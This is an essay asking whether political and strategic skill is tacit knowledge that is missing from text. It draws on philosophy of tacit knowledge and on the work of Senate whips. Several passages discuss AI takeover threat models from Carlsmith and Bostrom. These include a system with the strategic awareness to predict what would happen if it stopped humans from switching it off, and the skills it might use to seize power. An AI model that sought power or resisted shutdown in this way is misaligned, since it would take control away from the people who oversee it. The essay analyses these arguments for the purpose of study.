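# Does Political and Strategic Skill Depend on Tacit Knowledge Absent from Text?

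## What does it mean to call political skill tacit?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the standard example. Political skill, the ability to gain, keep and use power over other people's collective decisions, may be another, and some people have long believed that nobody learns it from books. People have recently applied that belief to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, which get most of their information about human affairs from written text. If the skill of winning power is missing from text, a model trained on everything ever published about politics might still be bad at practicing it, and some arguments about dangerous AI would be weaker than they look.

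Much depends on what "tacit" covers, which an example can help clarify. Each party in the US Senate has a whip, whose job is mainly to count heads and round up members for votes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Party Whips*. Suppose a senator has promised to support a bill. The afternoon before the vote, the whip has a brief, friendly exchange with the senator in a corridor and comes away convinced that the senator will break the promise. The whip can't tell a colleague why, beyond a feeling that something was off, but the senator does vote no the next day.

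Scenes like this were routine under Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate's Democrats in the 1950s. *The Presence of Fire*, Random House's excerpt from Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate*, describes Johnson prowling the chamber before a close vote. When the doors of the Republican cloakroom swung open, he might see a senator he was counting on in suspiciously friendly talk with a man from the White House. Johnson would wait for the senator to come out, check whether his vote was still firm, and if it was not, go straight off to find another vote. He was Majority Leader, not whip, but he did much of the whip's work himself, with a tally sheet in his pocket.

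### Four things behind a good count

It is tempting to put all this down to instinct. At least four different things are at work, however, and they come apart.

The story brings out know-how most, meaning the ability to do something well rather than knowledge of facts about it. Johnson saw that the friendliness was the wrong sort, and he knew when and how to ask. Slate's *Cool Whip* (2010), an explainer on the whip's job, illustrates how delicate the asking is. Senators do not like to admit that they will desert the leadership, so the whip's team approaches them informally, on the floor or in their offices. The team has to ask late enough that members don't have time to change their minds before the vote, but early enough that the whip still has time to win them back.

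But a whip also has private information, that is, facts known to few people and absent from public records. For *Growing the Vote*, the political scientist C. Lawrence Evans (2011) examined some 30,000 pages of archived whip records, mostly from the House of Representatives, where the procedure is more elaborate. Assistant whips put a question to the members in their charge and sort the answers into yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no, no, and various ways of not answering. Members reply frankly only if they trust the leadership to keep their answers from opponents and voters. In the 1960s some southern delegations, especially Texas, reported only totals, without names. One explanation, which the former Speaker Jim Wright gave Evans, is that the members did not want Johnson, by then in the White House, to learn their names and subject them to his notorious personal lobbying. A whip who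 has the full list may foresee a defection without any intuition, because the member has already told an assistant whip that he is leaning no.

Then there is standing, the trust, authority or position that makes others cooperate with someone. By Senate custom only Johnson could move that the chamber take up a bill from its calendar, and every senator had bills. When Charles Potter of Michigan pressed him in 1955 for a date on a fisheries treaty, Johnson answered that Potter had always cooperated with the leadership, which senators listening could hardly fail to understand. Sometimes the useful standing belongs to somebody else. The Washington Examiner's *Inside the team running John Barrasso’s high-wire whip operation* describes how Barrasso, the Republican whip, matches undecided senators with the colleague likeliest to persuade them. For Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the deciding vote on the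 2025 tax law, one such colleague was Dan Sullivan, Alaska's other senator. (Murkowski also won exemptions for Alaska after hours of bartering, so Sullivan's standing cannot have been the whole of it.)

The last factor is luck, such as the cloakroom doors opening at the right moment. In 2017 Senate Republicans lost the vote on their repeal of the Obama health care law when three of their own members voted no. HuffPost quoted Senator Richard Shelby, defending the whip, John Cornyn, as saying "all of us were wrong". An outsider cannot tell from the result whether Cornyn had counted badly or the outcome was open until the last minute. If the bill had passed, an outsider would have had just as little reason to praise his count.

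A rough way to separate private information, standing, luck and know-how is to imagine a newcomer taking over from a veteran. With the veteran's files and staff, the newcomer gets the private information. With the office, the newcomer also gets much of the standing, though not the trust that colleagues place in the veteran personally. Luck evens out over a long run of votes. Whatever the veteran still does better is know-how. Johnson probably had a lot of it. The Nation's *Chicken Wire and Telephone Calls*, a review of Caro's biography, calls him an expert counter of votes and a "reader of men". But the Random House excerpt also describes him reciting calendar numbers from memory and reporting on that morning's committee hearings as if he had sat in every one, feats that depended more on homework and other people's reports than on a sixth sense.

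### Polanyi on knowing and telling

In *The Tacit Dimension*, the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962) had already explained how this happens, in *Tacit Knowing*. A person can be aware of a thing by attending to it, which he called focal knowing, or by relying on it while attending to something else, which he called subsidiary knowing. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small muscular acts. The cyclist can perform these acts but cannot list them, and would wobble on trying to concentrate on them. Recognising a mood in a face has the same structure. We attend to the mood by relying on details of the eyes and mouth that we can name only vaguely, and this description fits the whip in the corridor almost exactly.

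In one experiment Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when the experimenters asked. They had learned a pattern they could not state, though the experimenters could state it because they had chosen the syllables. So when a person cannot state the pattern behind a judgment, someone else may be able to, and the pattern may still leave evidence that an observer can find.

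Polanyi accepted that tacitness comes in degrees. Studying a skilled worker's movements can reveal some of the acts that make up the skill, and this may help in training. But he thought such studies always remain incomplete, because the learner still has to find the knack of putting the acts together. Any instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil bridges through intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher did not manage to say. For example, a medical student who has memorized the textbook symptoms can do nothing with them before learning to apply them at the bedside.

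Polanyi's general thesis appeals to anyone who doubts that a machine could learn politics by reading, but it applies to every other subject too. He holds that all teaching leaves something unsaid, and that even understanding a plain sentence is a tacit act. Someone who relied on this thesis alone would have to expect text-trained systems to fail at chemistry and law as well. A sceptic about political skill therefore needs the narrower claim that politics depends more heavily on tacit knowledge than other subjects do, or on a kind that is harder to access.

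### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it has not been put into words. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something physical without being able to describe how. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, as the rules of a language do, and individuals draw on it as members of that group. Cycling requires at least two of these kinds, because balancing is somatic, while riding in traffic depends on a collective understanding of how road users behave.

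In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or an expert does not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Collins had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and came to think that much of what they could learn only from one another was of this kind. He holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. They cannot do the same for collective knowledge, as far as anyone can now foresee, though he allows that some future science of the social might change this. The kinds usually occur together, and while they remain untold they feel alike to the learner, who has to seek out the person who knows. Collins suspects that this is why nobody had distinguished them before.

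The whip draws on all three kinds. Knowing who owes whom a favour, and which two committee members are not on speaking terms, is relational knowledge. So is much of what passes for a veteran's instinct, such as the rule about asking neither too early nor too late, which Slate could print in a few lines. Noticing a flicker in a colleague's face, or keeping one's own voice level, is largely somatic. Some of Johnson's persuasion was also somatic. He would trap a senator on a low cloakroom couch with an arm on one side and a leg across the front.

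The collective part is harder to see because insiders take it for granted. Friendly talk with a White House aide is a warning sign only in a place with certain habits and at a certain point before a vote. What counts as a promise also depends on the setting. Evans describes members who tell the whip that they would rather vote against the party but will stay loyal "if needed". A newcomer would not know whether to record this as a yes or a no. How far the whip can rely on this pledge depends on what both sides understand "needed" to mean, and on what the party will think of a member who backs out. Evans found 94 clear cases in the completed counts for 1955 to 2002, more than two thirds of them under the Republican majorities of 1997 to 2002, so the understanding seems to change over time. Collins makes a similar point about a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but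 judging how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people will accept.

Two of the four things behind the whip's success, standing and luck, fall outside this scheme because they are not knowledge. Private information falls under the relational heading, because the person who holds a secret could tell it. So someone who says that political skill is tacit and therefore unavailable to a machine may be thinking of information that a person could simply tell the machine, or of something that isn't knowledge, such as standing or luck.

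### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model works through a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual next piece, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, so that the model would have given that piece a higher probability. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar or politics. It learns whatever improves its predictions, which can include regularities that no author ever stated, but only if they leave some trace in the text. For example, some sense of what negotiators want helps the model predict the next remark in a record of their negotiation.

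Reinforcement learning does not need written examples. The system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score may come from a person's rating, a program that checks an answer, or the result of a game. In self-play, the system practises a game against copies of itself, which makes it easy to get more practice. The method requires a great many attempts and a score that tracks the intended goal. Developers now commonly train the same model both on text and by reinforcement learning, so "trained on text" only partly describes it.

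### Where the question enters the argument about AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examines the worry about AI and power through a chain of six premises, from the feasibility of certain AI systems to humanity's permanent loss of control. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The AI systems he considers meet three conditions.

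Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. Agentic planning means that a system has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and acts on the plan. Strategic awareness means that this model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from switching it off, and would use the same understanding in its plans. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

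The objection from tacit knowledge applies mainly to advanced capability. Strategic awareness is mostly knowledge of causes and effects, and any student of politics has a fair amount of that. A system could represent quite accurately what a Senate majority would allow it to do and still have no idea how to put one together. Carlsmith also requires advanced capability only on *some* set of tasks, so a system that was hopeless at coalition building might still qualify through hacking and research.

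The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains a comparable list. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on taking control: strategizing (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition), social manipulation (which includes getting people's support), improving its own intelligence, hacking, technology research and making money. Two features of the list bear on the sceptic's case. Bostrom defines the powers relative to other agents nearby, so a system would need to outdo its actual opponents rather than an ideal statesman. He also thinks one skill may produce another, so a system good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked.

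Critics say lists like these mistake cleverness for power. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that predictions of AI apocalypse "overrate the power of raw intelligence". It opens by imagining a villain who has only a fiendish intellect and so must work through accomplices, using persuasion, bribery and blackmail.

### The sceptical argument in five premises

That picture runs together several possible reasons for doubt. The one that turns on tacit knowledge goes as follows.

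1. Winning and keeping power takes political skill.
2. Political skill is largely tacit.
3. What is tacit is not in text.
4. A system trained on text therefore lacks political skill.
5. Interaction with people, or with simulations of them, cannot cheaply supply it.

If all five premises hold, a system that learned mostly from text will not become good at gaining power any time soon. The fourth premise is inferred from the second and third. The fifth is needed because the argument would not be reassuring if the system could gain the missing skill through a few weeks of practice.

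Historians and social scientists are best placed to study whether gaining power requires political skill at all. They can compare leaders who had similar positions but different abilities, and ask how much of the outcome was due to timing, money or inherited connections. If skill turns out to matter little, an unskilled system might gain power by other means, and a brilliant one might fail to gain any because nobody has reason to deal with it.

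The idea that political skill is tacit belongs to a long philosophical tradition going back to Aristotle's practical wisdom, the capacity to judge well what to do in a particular case. The idea can also be tested. If it is true, people who learned politics or strategy mainly from books should do worse than people who learned it by doing, and years in office should make politicians measurably better at something.

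Tacit knowledge is not necessarily absent from text. Knowledge is tacit when the person who has it has not put it into words, but it is absent from text only when it cannot be inferred from anything anyone has written, which is a much stronger condition. Evans compared the whips' private counts with the recorded votes and found that members who switched in between usually moved towards their party's position. This tendency can be found in the records even if no member ever described it. But the whip counts are missing altogether for the House Democrats in 1987, 1988 and 1990, and many of the rest are in the archived papers of former leaders, so models may not have trained on them. Some of what mattered was never written down. Before certain telephone calls, Johnson would open the door of the booth and look round the corner to see whether anyone could overhear. Assessing the premise therefore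 requires a survey of what the written record contains for each of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, and evidence of how much a reader can recover from it.

Experiments can test whether text-trained systems lack political skill. Researchers can have models predict what people will do, try to change their minds, negotiate with them, or play games that involve forming and betraying alliances. Success would count against the sceptic, wherever the skill came from. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model with political skill could still do badly if it lacked information or standing. A fair comparison with a veteran party whip would give the model the same files and official position.

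The key word in the last premise is "cheaply". Human politicians get little practice by the standards of machine learning. The House majority's whips ran about nine counts a year between 1955 and 1972, and about 55 a year between 1995 and 2002. A full count covered some two hundred members or more, and each answer was a forecast that could be checked against the roll call. Even so, reinforcement learning typically takes far more attempts than that, and nobody can run the Senate again from the start. But as Carlsmith points out, people can copy artificial systems and transfer information between them much more easily than with brains, so what one copy learned from a failed negotiation could be available to all. To decide the matter, we would need evidence on whether a system that has practised on simulated people, or on its own copies, does better with real people.

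## Why have philosophers said that political judgment cannot be learned from books?

Philosophers have given at least four reasons for the second premise of the sceptical argument, that political skill is largely tacit. Aristotle thought that politics deals with particular cases, which people get to know only through experience. Immanuel Kant and Gilbert Ryle pointed out that no set of rules can specify how to apply those same rules. Michael Oakeshott held that a political tradition passes from master to apprentice. Isaiah Berlin held that a statesman pieces together more details than anyone could sort and label.

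These philosophers gave different reasons, though people who cite them together tend to treat them as making one point. Any of the reasons could be right even if the others are wrong, and some matter more than others for something that learns by reading. The philosophers were arguing with sophists, with other philosophers, or with people who hoped to turn government into a science, so it takes some work to see what their reasons imply for a language model.

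### Aristotle on particulars

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that political wisdom and practical wisdom (phronesis, which some translators call prudence) are the same disposition, applied to a city in the first case and to one's own life in the second. As evidence that this disposition is not a science, he observes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, yet nobody seems to come across a young person with practical wisdom. A bright student can grasp the abstractions of mathematics straight away, but practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particulars, which takes years to acquire. Aristotle adds that in subjects that rest on experience, the young use the proper language without conviction.

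Aristotle uses drinking water to illustrate the role of particulars. A person deciding whether to drink may not know that heavy water is bad, or may not know that the water in front of him is heavy. Study can correct the first mistake, but correcting the second takes a kind of perception, which Aristotle compares to seeing that a figure is a triangle. He advises listening to experienced people, even when they cannot prove what they say, because "experience has given them an eye", in another translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

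In Book 10 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle criticizes the sophists, who taught rhetoric and public affairs for money, for thinking it easy to learn legislation by collecting well-regarded laws and choosing the best. He says the choosing is the hard part, as it is in music. He adds that people don't seem to become doctors by studying textbooks either, even though medical textbooks explain which treatments suit which kinds of patient. Only doctors who already have experience find them useful.

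Aristotle also argues from the behaviour of politicians, who do not write or lecture about their skill or make statesmen of their sons and friends, though they could leave them nothing better. He infers that they cannot pass the skill on, because they would if they could. The inference is weak. Politicians since his time have written many memoirs, and a politician who keeps quiet may do so because his methods are secret or discreditable, in which case the knowledge is tacit only in Collins's relational sense. A son may fail for lack of talent, or because his father's allies dislike him.

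The argument depends on two claims. The first, that general rules do not settle particular cases, is hard to dispute. The second, that people come to know particulars only by living through them, is much more doubtful. Caro's biography of Johnson consists almost entirely of particulars, down to who was sitting on which couch. Someone who had read thousands of such books would have met more political situations, at second hand, than any statesman meets in a career. But the statesman had to act before knowing how things would turn out, while the reader gets details that the biographer has already picked out because they proved important. This is a real loss, because noticing which details are important is much of what Aristotle means by having an eye.

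The heavy water raises a separate problem. A reader cannot learn from any library what is in this particular cup, but an experienced statesman who had just arrived in town would not know either. Both lack a fact about the present that somebody could tell them.

Aristotle himself saw some use in written records. He thought that people who study collections of laws without experience will not judge them rightly unless they have a natural gift, but that they "may perhaps become more intelligent in such matters". A few lines later he says he will use the constitutions he has collected to study what preserves and what destroys states. He was a foreigner in Athens and could not hold office there, and he evidently expected to learn something about keeping power from reading.

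Part of Aristotle's distrust of books concerns moral character rather than power. Much of the end of Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* explains why arguments fail to make people good. Aristotle says that most people respond to fear rather than shame, and that good habits have to prepare the soul for argument, as a farmer prepares soil for seed. He thinks practical wisdom requires good character, but he grants that a scoundrel can have what is usually translated as "cleverness", the ability to find the means to whatever one wants. Someone who only wants power can manage with cleverness, so this part of his argument gives no reason to think that a power-seeker needs more than books.

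### Kant, Ryle and rules for applying rules

Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) defines the power of judgment as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*), which means recognising that a rule covers a particular thing. Kant argues that there could be no rules for doing this, because applying them would itself require judgment. He concludes that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He adds that a lack of judgment is what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that there is no remedy for it. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them.

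The whip's work shows how the series of rules starts. Suppose a novice wants to follow Slate's rule about asking members neither too early nor too late, but without using any judgment.

1. The novice must first decide whether Tuesday afternoon is too early. The rule does not mention Tuesday.
2. A colleague supplies a second rule, that it is too early while the text of the bill is still changing. Now the novice must decide whether the text is still changing, when the sponsors have agreed on everything except one date.
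3. The colleague supplies a third rule, that minor changes do not count. The novice must decide whether the date is minor, and for one senator it may be the whole point of the bill.

The colleague can keep adding rules indefinitely, because every new rule contains some general term, such as "minor", that the novice still has to match to the case at hand. The series stops only when someone sees, without further guidance, that the case fits.

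Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) makes a similar argument about intelligence in general. Ryle rejects the view, which he calls intellectualist, that acting intelligently means first considering a truth about how to act and then following it. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required first considering another truth, and doing that well required considering a third, nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where no one can borrow money because no one has any to lend.

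Ryle's best-known illustration is a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he knows. The opponent learns them all by heart and still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may think of it but not see that it applies or how to use it. Ryle also borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, and still doesn't see it. More premises will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others. People can reason and cook before anyone writes logic or recipes, and the writers take their principles from what those people already do.

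Philosophers dispute how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the regress in several ways and gives a reply to each. In the most literal version, a person must contemplate a piece of knowledge before using it, and contemplating is a further action that requires know-how. The philosopher Carl Ginet objected that a person leaving a room automatically uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without putting it into words. Defenders of Ryle can drop contemplation and say only that a person needs know-how to employ a fact. But the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that a person should then need further know-how to employ know-how, so Ryle faces a regress of his own. These replies don't refute the more modest conclusion that people can act intelligently on what they know without consulting it, which some scholars think is all Ryle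 wanted to show. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of an instruction manual, which helps only someone who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to turn one.

A language model learns by generalising from cases. Each correction in pretraining changes its responses directly, so it never has to find an instruction and then work out how to follow it. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, stored specialists' rules and looked up the ones that seemed to match. It was fair to worry that those programs were in the position of the stupid chess player, with every maxim in memory and no idea what to do with them. If the regress does not stop people from acquiring judgment, it does not stop a language model either.

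Ryle considered something close to generalising from cases. An intellectualist might say that a cook's skill is knowledge of many truths of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such". Ryle answers that a person could accept any number of these and still not know how to cook. He adds that drawing sound generalisations is itself a skill, which cannot depend on first learning a further generalisation about how to draw them. The second answer is correct, so every learner must start with some way of learning that did not come from a stated rule. Human beings are born with one. A language model's way of learning comes from the design of its network and the procedure that corrects it, and the model needs no information about either.

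On Ryle's own account, training ends the regress. A teacher can instruct a pupil in truths, but the pupil learns methods through exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by examples. The philosopher Julia Tanney illustrates the consequence in *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Her puppy Rasteau learned to sit on command within a few days, through drill, reward and correction, and nobody would suppose that he had grasped a proposition. Tanney doubts whether a purely mechanical process should be called thinking. But someone worried about a system that is good at gaining power has little reason to care what the process is called if the system performs well enough.

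Ryle draws two distinctions that are more useful to the sceptic than the regress. A circus seal can perform complicated tricks perfectly by blind habit, whereas a recruit learning to read maps learns to judge his own mistakes. A language model might have acquired only habits like the seal's, and if so it should fail when circumstances change. Ryle also distinguishes knowing how to act from knowing how to advise, since some people give good advice but behave foolishly. In pretraining, a model practises producing what people write, and much of what they write about politics is commentary and advice, so it could become an excellent adviser but a poor party whip.

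The regress argument, like Polanyi's thesis, applies to more than politics. Ryle lists mathematics, along with tactics and literary style, among the things that teachers can inculcate but not simply impart, although Aristotle used mathematics as his example of a subject that the young can master.

### Oakeshott and Scott on apprenticeship

The English political philosopher Oakeshott made the case for learning by apprenticeship in his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics". According to Falck's *Romanticism in Politics*, Oakeshott finds two kinds of knowledge in any art or activity. Technical knowledge can be put into rules, such as the recipes in a cookery book. Practical knowledge exists only in use, as when a cook senses that tonight the recipe is wrong. By "Rationalism" Oakeshott means the belief that all knowledge is technical. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education describes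 it as the belief that a "guidebook" of explicit rules and abstract principles can convey the essentials of any practice. Oakeshott did not object to reasoning itself, and Gergely (2004), in *Oakeshott and 'Rationalism'*, distinguishes his target from the ordinary use of reason in inquiry.

A book can convey technique, according to Oakeshott, but practical knowledge requires a master. In a passage that a website reprinted as *Rationalism in Education* (2015), he describes the pupil working beside a master who, while teaching a technique, "also imparts the sort of knowledge that cannot be taught". The master has no way of explaining this knowledge. The pupil picks it up through long contact with someone who is constantly exercising it. In politics it consists mostly of familiarity with the local tradition of political behaviour. That is why, as an FEE review of Oakeshott puts his view, one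 can learn to behave correctly only at the side of an experienced politician, unless one is "born old" like the younger Pitt. (Pitt became Britain's prime minister at 24. His father had led a government before him, so he had hardly lacked a master.)

Oakeshott's chief example of a book that tries to replace this education is Machiavelli's *The Prince*. He calls it a crib, like the translation a schoolboy uses to get through a Latin text without having learned Latin. Hereditary rulers had grown up in a tradition and could draw on their families' experience, so they generally knew how to behave. The new rulers of Renaissance Italy had only the qualities that had won them power, and Machiavelli wrote the short cut they needed. Oakeshott does not accuse him of believing that the book was enough, since Machiavelli also offered the prince his own services, which would have made up for whatever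 it left out. Later readers mistook the technique for the whole of politics.

Oakeshott's contrast between the two kinds of ruler supports his argument less than he suggests. He attributes the hereditary prince's advantage to education, but Machiavelli gives another explanation in the second chapter of *The Prince*. The subjects are used to the ruling family, so a prince of ordinary ability can keep his state simply by leaving old customs alone. A hereditary prince would have this standing even if he had learned nothing from his father. To find out what the education contributed, one would have to compare rulers with equal standing but different upbringings.

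Apprenticeship provides several things, not all of them know-how. An apprentice in a whip's office hears private information and meets people who will later return the apprentice's calls. The apprentice also watches what the master does, which may differ from how the master would describe it, and tries things in front of someone who can correct mistakes.

Text can supply some of what an apprentice learns by watching. A crib reduces politics to maxims, but letters, diaries and transcripts of debates show politicians at work, and often reveal more than the politicians realised. Someone who had read a vast number of these would be closer to an apprentice than to the owner of a crib. This reader would still miss whatever the writers thought too obvious to mention, which in an old institution is a great deal. Reading also gives no chance to try a move on a real colleague and see the response.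 If Oakeshott is right, this lack of practice deserves more attention than the gaps in what was written down.

The political scientist James C. Scott made a related case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of grand government schemes that failed. He revived the Greek word *metis*, the cunning of Odysseus, which the Greeks connected with seizing the right moment. Scott uses it for the practical skills and acquired intelligence people use to handle constantly changing surroundings. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean by general principles of navigation hands the ship over at the harbour mouth to a pilot who knows the local currents and shoals.

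One of Scott's own examples shows that such knowledge can be local and still be put into words. According to tradition, Squanto, a Native American, advised English settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This is better advice than a date in an almanac, because oaks come into leaf early in a warm spring and late in a cold one. It also fits into one short sentence. The settlers had not read it anywhere because the people who knew it had not written it down.

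Scott also discusses the work-to-rule strike, which reveals knowledge that is harder to put into a sentence. When Paris taxi drivers want to protest, they obey every traffic regulation, and traffic jams. Traffic normally flows because drivers depart from the code in countless small ways that nobody has ever listed. The US Senate, which does much of its business by unanimously agreeing to set its rules aside, would probably get stuck just as badly if it followed them strictly.

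### Berlin on what fits with what

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, first gave *Political Judgement* as a BBC radio talk in 1957. In the version that the *New York Review of Books* later printed, Berlin (1996) asks what Bismarck knew that Emperor Joseph II of Austria did not. Joseph was better read and very probably cleverer, yet Berlin considers him politically inept and Bismarck perhaps the most effective statesman of the nineteenth century.

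Berlin did not think the missing knowledge was a science of politics. He imagines a statesman in a crisis who hires specialists to collect similar cases from history and extract laws from them. They would find few cases, and what those cases had in common would be too thin to help with the decision. The statesman needs to understand the situation "in its full uniqueness", whether in Petrograd in 1917 or in Prague in 1968. Berlin compares him to a driver in a desperate hurry who comes to a rickety bridge. Knowing some engineering would help the driver only if it had already become a half-instinctive skill.

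On Berlin's account, Bismarck had a power of integration. Political life consists of details that are "too many, too swift, too intermingled" for anyone to pin down and label separately. A good statesman sees them as one pattern, with a sense of "what fits with what, what springs from what, what leads to what". Berlin compares this to the way trainers know their animals. In *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, Hörcher (2026) places this ability in the Aristotelian tradition and notes that Berlin often describes it in terms of the senses, as a political eye, nose or ear.

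Berlin insists that his metaphors describe nothing occult. He thinks everyone integrates details in this way to some extent, and that Bismarck did it over a wider field. He also rejects the romantic notion that the most important things are too deep for words. He thinks people should put into words whatever they can, and he allows that a science of politics may be "not impossible in principle". But he objects that a science has to simplify, and that politics has too many small, dissimilar parts for a simplified account to capture.

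This objection applies to learning from cases by keeping only what they have in common. A system with billions of adjustable parameters can keep much more. It can retain a very large number of weak regularities, each of which holds only when certain other features are present, and apply them together to a new case. That makes it more like Berlin's Bismarck than like the social scientists Berlin was attacking, but it does not show that the system's results are good. Berlin's point about numbers also still stands, because there have been few revolutions and no amount of capacity makes up for a shortage of examples.

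Berlin's essay also claims that Bismarck, Talleyrand and Franklin Roosevelt shared their special understanding of life with the great psychological novelists, and that Newton, Einstein and even Freud conspicuously lacked it. Tolstoy and Proust could tell what matters from what does not, and could convey how the same events look to different people. According to Hörcher, Berlin's companion essay "The Sense of Reality" credits historians with the same capacity. But novelists and historians do their work in writing. If Tolstoy used this capacity in *War and Peace*, much of what he understood about people must be in the text, in scenes rather than in maxims. This makes it harder to use Berlin to support the third premise, that what is tacit is not in text.

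The sceptic can answer that reading Tolstoy does not give people his skill. They recognise that a scene is true to life, but they could not have written it, and they are no better at guessing what a real minister will do next. This is true of most readers, but they do not stop at every line to predict the next one and then correct themselves, as a model does in pretraining, so their experience is a poor guide to what the page contains. A more serious difficulty is that Tolstoy was not a statesman. Disraeli was both a novelist and prime minister, but if understanding people were enough, there ought to be many more like him. Something else must be necessary, perhaps a desire for power or a tolerance for criticism, and Berlin does not say what.

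His evidence for the gift is also weaker than his description of it. He chooses his statesmen largely because they succeeded, then explains their success by their judgment. At the end he remarks that men of good judgment seem to have good luck more often than others, and calls this worth pondering. One explanation is that lucky people get a reputation for good judgment.

Berlin's examples of failure are a bigger problem for his account. He includes Robespierre, Lenin, Hitler and Stalin among the reformers who ignored the medium in which they worked, and he counts some of them as inept "at realizing at least their positive ends". Yet all four gained enormous power, and Stalin kept it until he died. Either these men had more political judgment than Berlin allows, or a person can seize a state and hold it for decades without it. This matters for AI because the worry there is about who gains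 control of a society, while Berlin was asking who achieves their aims for it.

### Is know-how knowledge of facts after all?

Ryle's distinction between know-how and knowledge of facts was the standard view among philosophers for half a century. Then Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked it in "Knowing How" (2001). They argued that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that such and such is a way to swim. Part of their case is that "She knows how to swim" has the same grammatical form as "she knows where to swim" and "she knows when to swim", which plainly report knowledge of facts. Since sentences can state facts, a sceptic who accepted this could no longer argue that political skill is missing from text merely because it is know-how.

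The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an obvious counterexample. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true. The beginner now knows that this is a way to swim, but would still drown if thrown into the pool.

Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner does not grasp the fact in the right way. People can know the same fact under different "modes of presentation". A man who sees in a shop mirror that somebody's coat is on fire may take a moment to realise that the coat is his own. In a sense he saw the same fact all along, but he tears the coat off only when he thinks of the fact as being about himself. On their account, a swimmer similarly knows the fact about swimming under a *practical* mode of presentation, which the beginner lacks.

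It is hard to say what this practical mode is without mentioning the ability to swim. If grasping the fact practically just means being able to act on it in the water, then the ability accounts for the know-how and the fact adds very little. The philosopher John Koethe suspected that Stanley and Williamson had reintroduced know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes cannot adequately solve the problem of the drowning beginner. Tanney thinks the appeal reopens Ryle's regress, because grasping the fact under the correct mode looks like one more thing a person can get right or wrong.

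Stanley later explored a reply that does not rely on practical modes. He suggested that the beginner has learned only how he could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. Glick answers with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown, as the beginner would.

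This dispute matters less to the argument about text than its length suggests. Both sides agree that the beginner has heard a true sentence about how to swim and still cannot swim. Even if what the beginner lacks is a practical grasp of a fact, that grasp is no easier to learn from a book.

Carlotta Pavese's defense of practical modes is more helpful here, although it too has critics. She models them on computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations a given machine can already carry out and specify how to combine them. On her view, a person represents a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can execute, down to the smallest step. So whether someone can learn a skill from a text depends on the reader as well as the text. For example, a cook can follow the instruction "Reduce the sauce" as written, but a child would not know what to do.

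In a negotiation by letter, the elementary operations consist of putting words together, which a language model can already do. But a system that handles only text cannot trap a senator on a low couch or hear his voice change when he says he is still firm. Even where a model has all the elementary operations, it still has to combine them well, which Ryle's stupid chess player could not do even though he could move every piece. In politics, that means making the right offer to the right person at a moment when that person can accept it.

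## Have strategists who learned from books done badly?

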